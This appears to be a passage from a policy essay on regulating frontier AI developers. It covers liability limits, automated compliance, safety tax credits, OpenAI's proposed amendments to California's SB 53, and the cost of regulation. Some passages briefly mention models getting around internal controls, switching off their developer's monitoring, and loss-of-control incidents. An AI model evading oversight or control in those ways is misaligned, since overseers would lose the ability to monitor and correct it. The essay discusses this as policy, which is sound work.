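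Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose Larkfield's assets are worth $1 billion, and two months of tests would cost it $34 million, including the delay. If the tests would cut the chance of a medical fault that would cost $200 million from 25% to 5%, they would save Larkfield $40 million on average, so they would be worth running. Suppose instead that they would cut the chance of a biological attack that would cost $50 billion from 2% to 1%. The tests would save the public $500 million on average. But Larkfield cannot lose more than the $1 billion it has, so they would save the company only $10 million, and it would skip them.

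Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Lawmakers could require such a company to buy insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect its safety work. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, and it would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases when the same conduct could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. The company would then pay for some of the risk before a disaster happened, but judges would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been.

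Victims must also prove what caused their injury. An attacker might have used Larkfield's model, two of its rivals' models and a textbook. Each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its own product, and the developers might hold the records that could settle the question. Larkfield could make proof harder by deleting its records early, unless the law required it to keep them.

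Larkfield could also move its riskiest product into a small subsidiary with few assets. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries, which suggested that larger companies were avoiding liability this way. Liability can also discourage companies from investigating problems. If Larkfield studies the Portuguese problem and then does nothing, a victim's lawyer will use the study in court, so some managers would rather not commission it.

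### Cheaper safety work, and rewards for doing it

Larkfield would resist less if safety work cost less. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to cheaply do many compliance tasks, such as running evaluations, watching for incidents and compiling reports. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think falling costs could make the choice easier.

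One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do enough of the work to bring the cost of compliance below a set amount. For example, a law might require the two-month test only once AI agents could run it for $200,000. This would spare small companies an expense they could not afford. If the agents also finished in a week, that would remove most of the delay, which matters more to Larkfield than the $4 million.

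However, the danger might arrive before the trigger is met. AI agents that can competently test whether a model would help make a weapon may themselves know much of what is needed to make one. A trigger is therefore better suited to routine reporting than to preventing catastrophes.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators could treat the proper use of such tools as evidence of compliance. A reluctant developer would look for the most lenient tool on the market. It could also use AI to write a long, polished safety framework in an afternoon, which would make symbolic compliance easier. O'Keefe and Frazier also want regulators to automate some of their own work, which might help them keep up with the paperwork. They accept that automation will not eliminate the cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard.

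Governments could also reward safety work. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recommends tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and public awards. Arbel thinks such rewards suit current politics in Washington because they impose no duties on companies. The proposal is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to shift the spending of well-funded drug companies toward research on rare diseases.

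AI developers also have money they could spend on safety. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A tax credit might have strengthened the team's case for more of it.

Companies could abuse such a credit by relabeling ordinary research. Larkfield could describe work that made its model more accurate as safety work, and many safety benchmarks would support the claim because scores on them rise with general ability. Arbel takes this problem seriously and proposes audits, but doubts that companies would design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, since they already spend as much as they want on capabilities. That may be true, but without any elaborate scheme, Larkfield could claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and the public would pay without getting any extra safety.

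Arbel's evidence for awards is weaker. It includes the low injury rates in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which are a condition of membership.

Government purchasing gives officials more control, because they can write a safety requirement into the contract and stop paying if the company breaks it. California already requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, StateScoop reports. But officials can't use contracts to influence a developer that doesn't want the government as a customer, and an agency that badly wants a particular model may overlook its faults. A developer could also sell the government a carefully tested version and sell everyone else a different one.

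### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

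OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident, covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party’s confidential information". This fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It would probably not cover a model that switched off its own developer's monitoring, or one that broke another company's computers without compromising confidential information. A reluctant developer could therefore support the amendment and still not report some alarming events.

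The broader Assure Act would extend reporting to the kinds of loss-of-control incident that several developers disclosed last summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report these incidents, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses several possible motives for OpenAI's request. OpenAI said it wanted to raise the standard of safety and security across the industry. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing failure. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in systems for controlling AI, suggested that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for them. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

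The third explanation has a weakness. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large companies, so the amendment would not burden a start-up unless lawmakers also lowered the revenue threshold. OpenAI's large rivals are a more likely target. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused expensive delays to its research, so it had a good commercial reason to want Google and Anthropic to bear the same burden.

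Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and lawmakers may not need to know. They can ask whether the amendment would make a reluctant company safer, and whether its wording leaves out anything OpenAI would find inconvenient.

OpenAI has continued to support some regulation. In September it backed California's two auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. That request could reflect different motives, since a federal law could override stricter state ones.

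### Who can afford all this, and who would do the work

All these remedies cost money. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, which seems bearable, but some industries pay far more. In nuclear plants, special quality requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. Critics of AI regulation fear a similar outcome, in which each rule seems reasonable but the rules together make useful products too expensive to build. Delaying an AI model also delays any help it could give doctors or scientists, and the people who would have benefited seldom know what they missed.

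The burden would fall most heavily on small companies. If a year of audits, safety cases and insurance cost $20 million, Larkfield would spend about 3% of its revenue on them, while a company with $30 million in revenue would spend two-thirds. OpenAI made this argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, telling Newsom that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

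Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller companies. The Assure Act would apply some requirements to every frontier developer, but its strongest only to those spending more than $100 million. An exemption keeps the market open, but a small company might build a dangerous model as training becomes cheaper, and a reluctant developer might keep its spending just below the threshold. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would avoid both problems if regulators could measure them reliably.

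The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, raised another objection to California's auditing laws, warning that the state was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A developer that has to satisfy several auditors may spend more on paperwork without running any better tests. California could reduce this cost by accepting another government's evaluation when that evaluation is at least as demanding as its own.

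Money cannot quickly solve the shortage of experts. Embedded evaluation, approval decisions and re-checks all require people who understand frontier models, and developers want to hire the same people. For example, an adviser on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' study of SB 53 has since joined OpenAI. If the state hired 50 specialists away from developers' safety teams, it would know more about the models, but the developers would have fewer people working to make them safe.

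California may have to make some of these decisions soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). There are too few evaluators to cover every developer, so the state could send them first to the companies with the most capable models and the worst records, then choose some of the others at random so that no company could count on avoiding evaluation.
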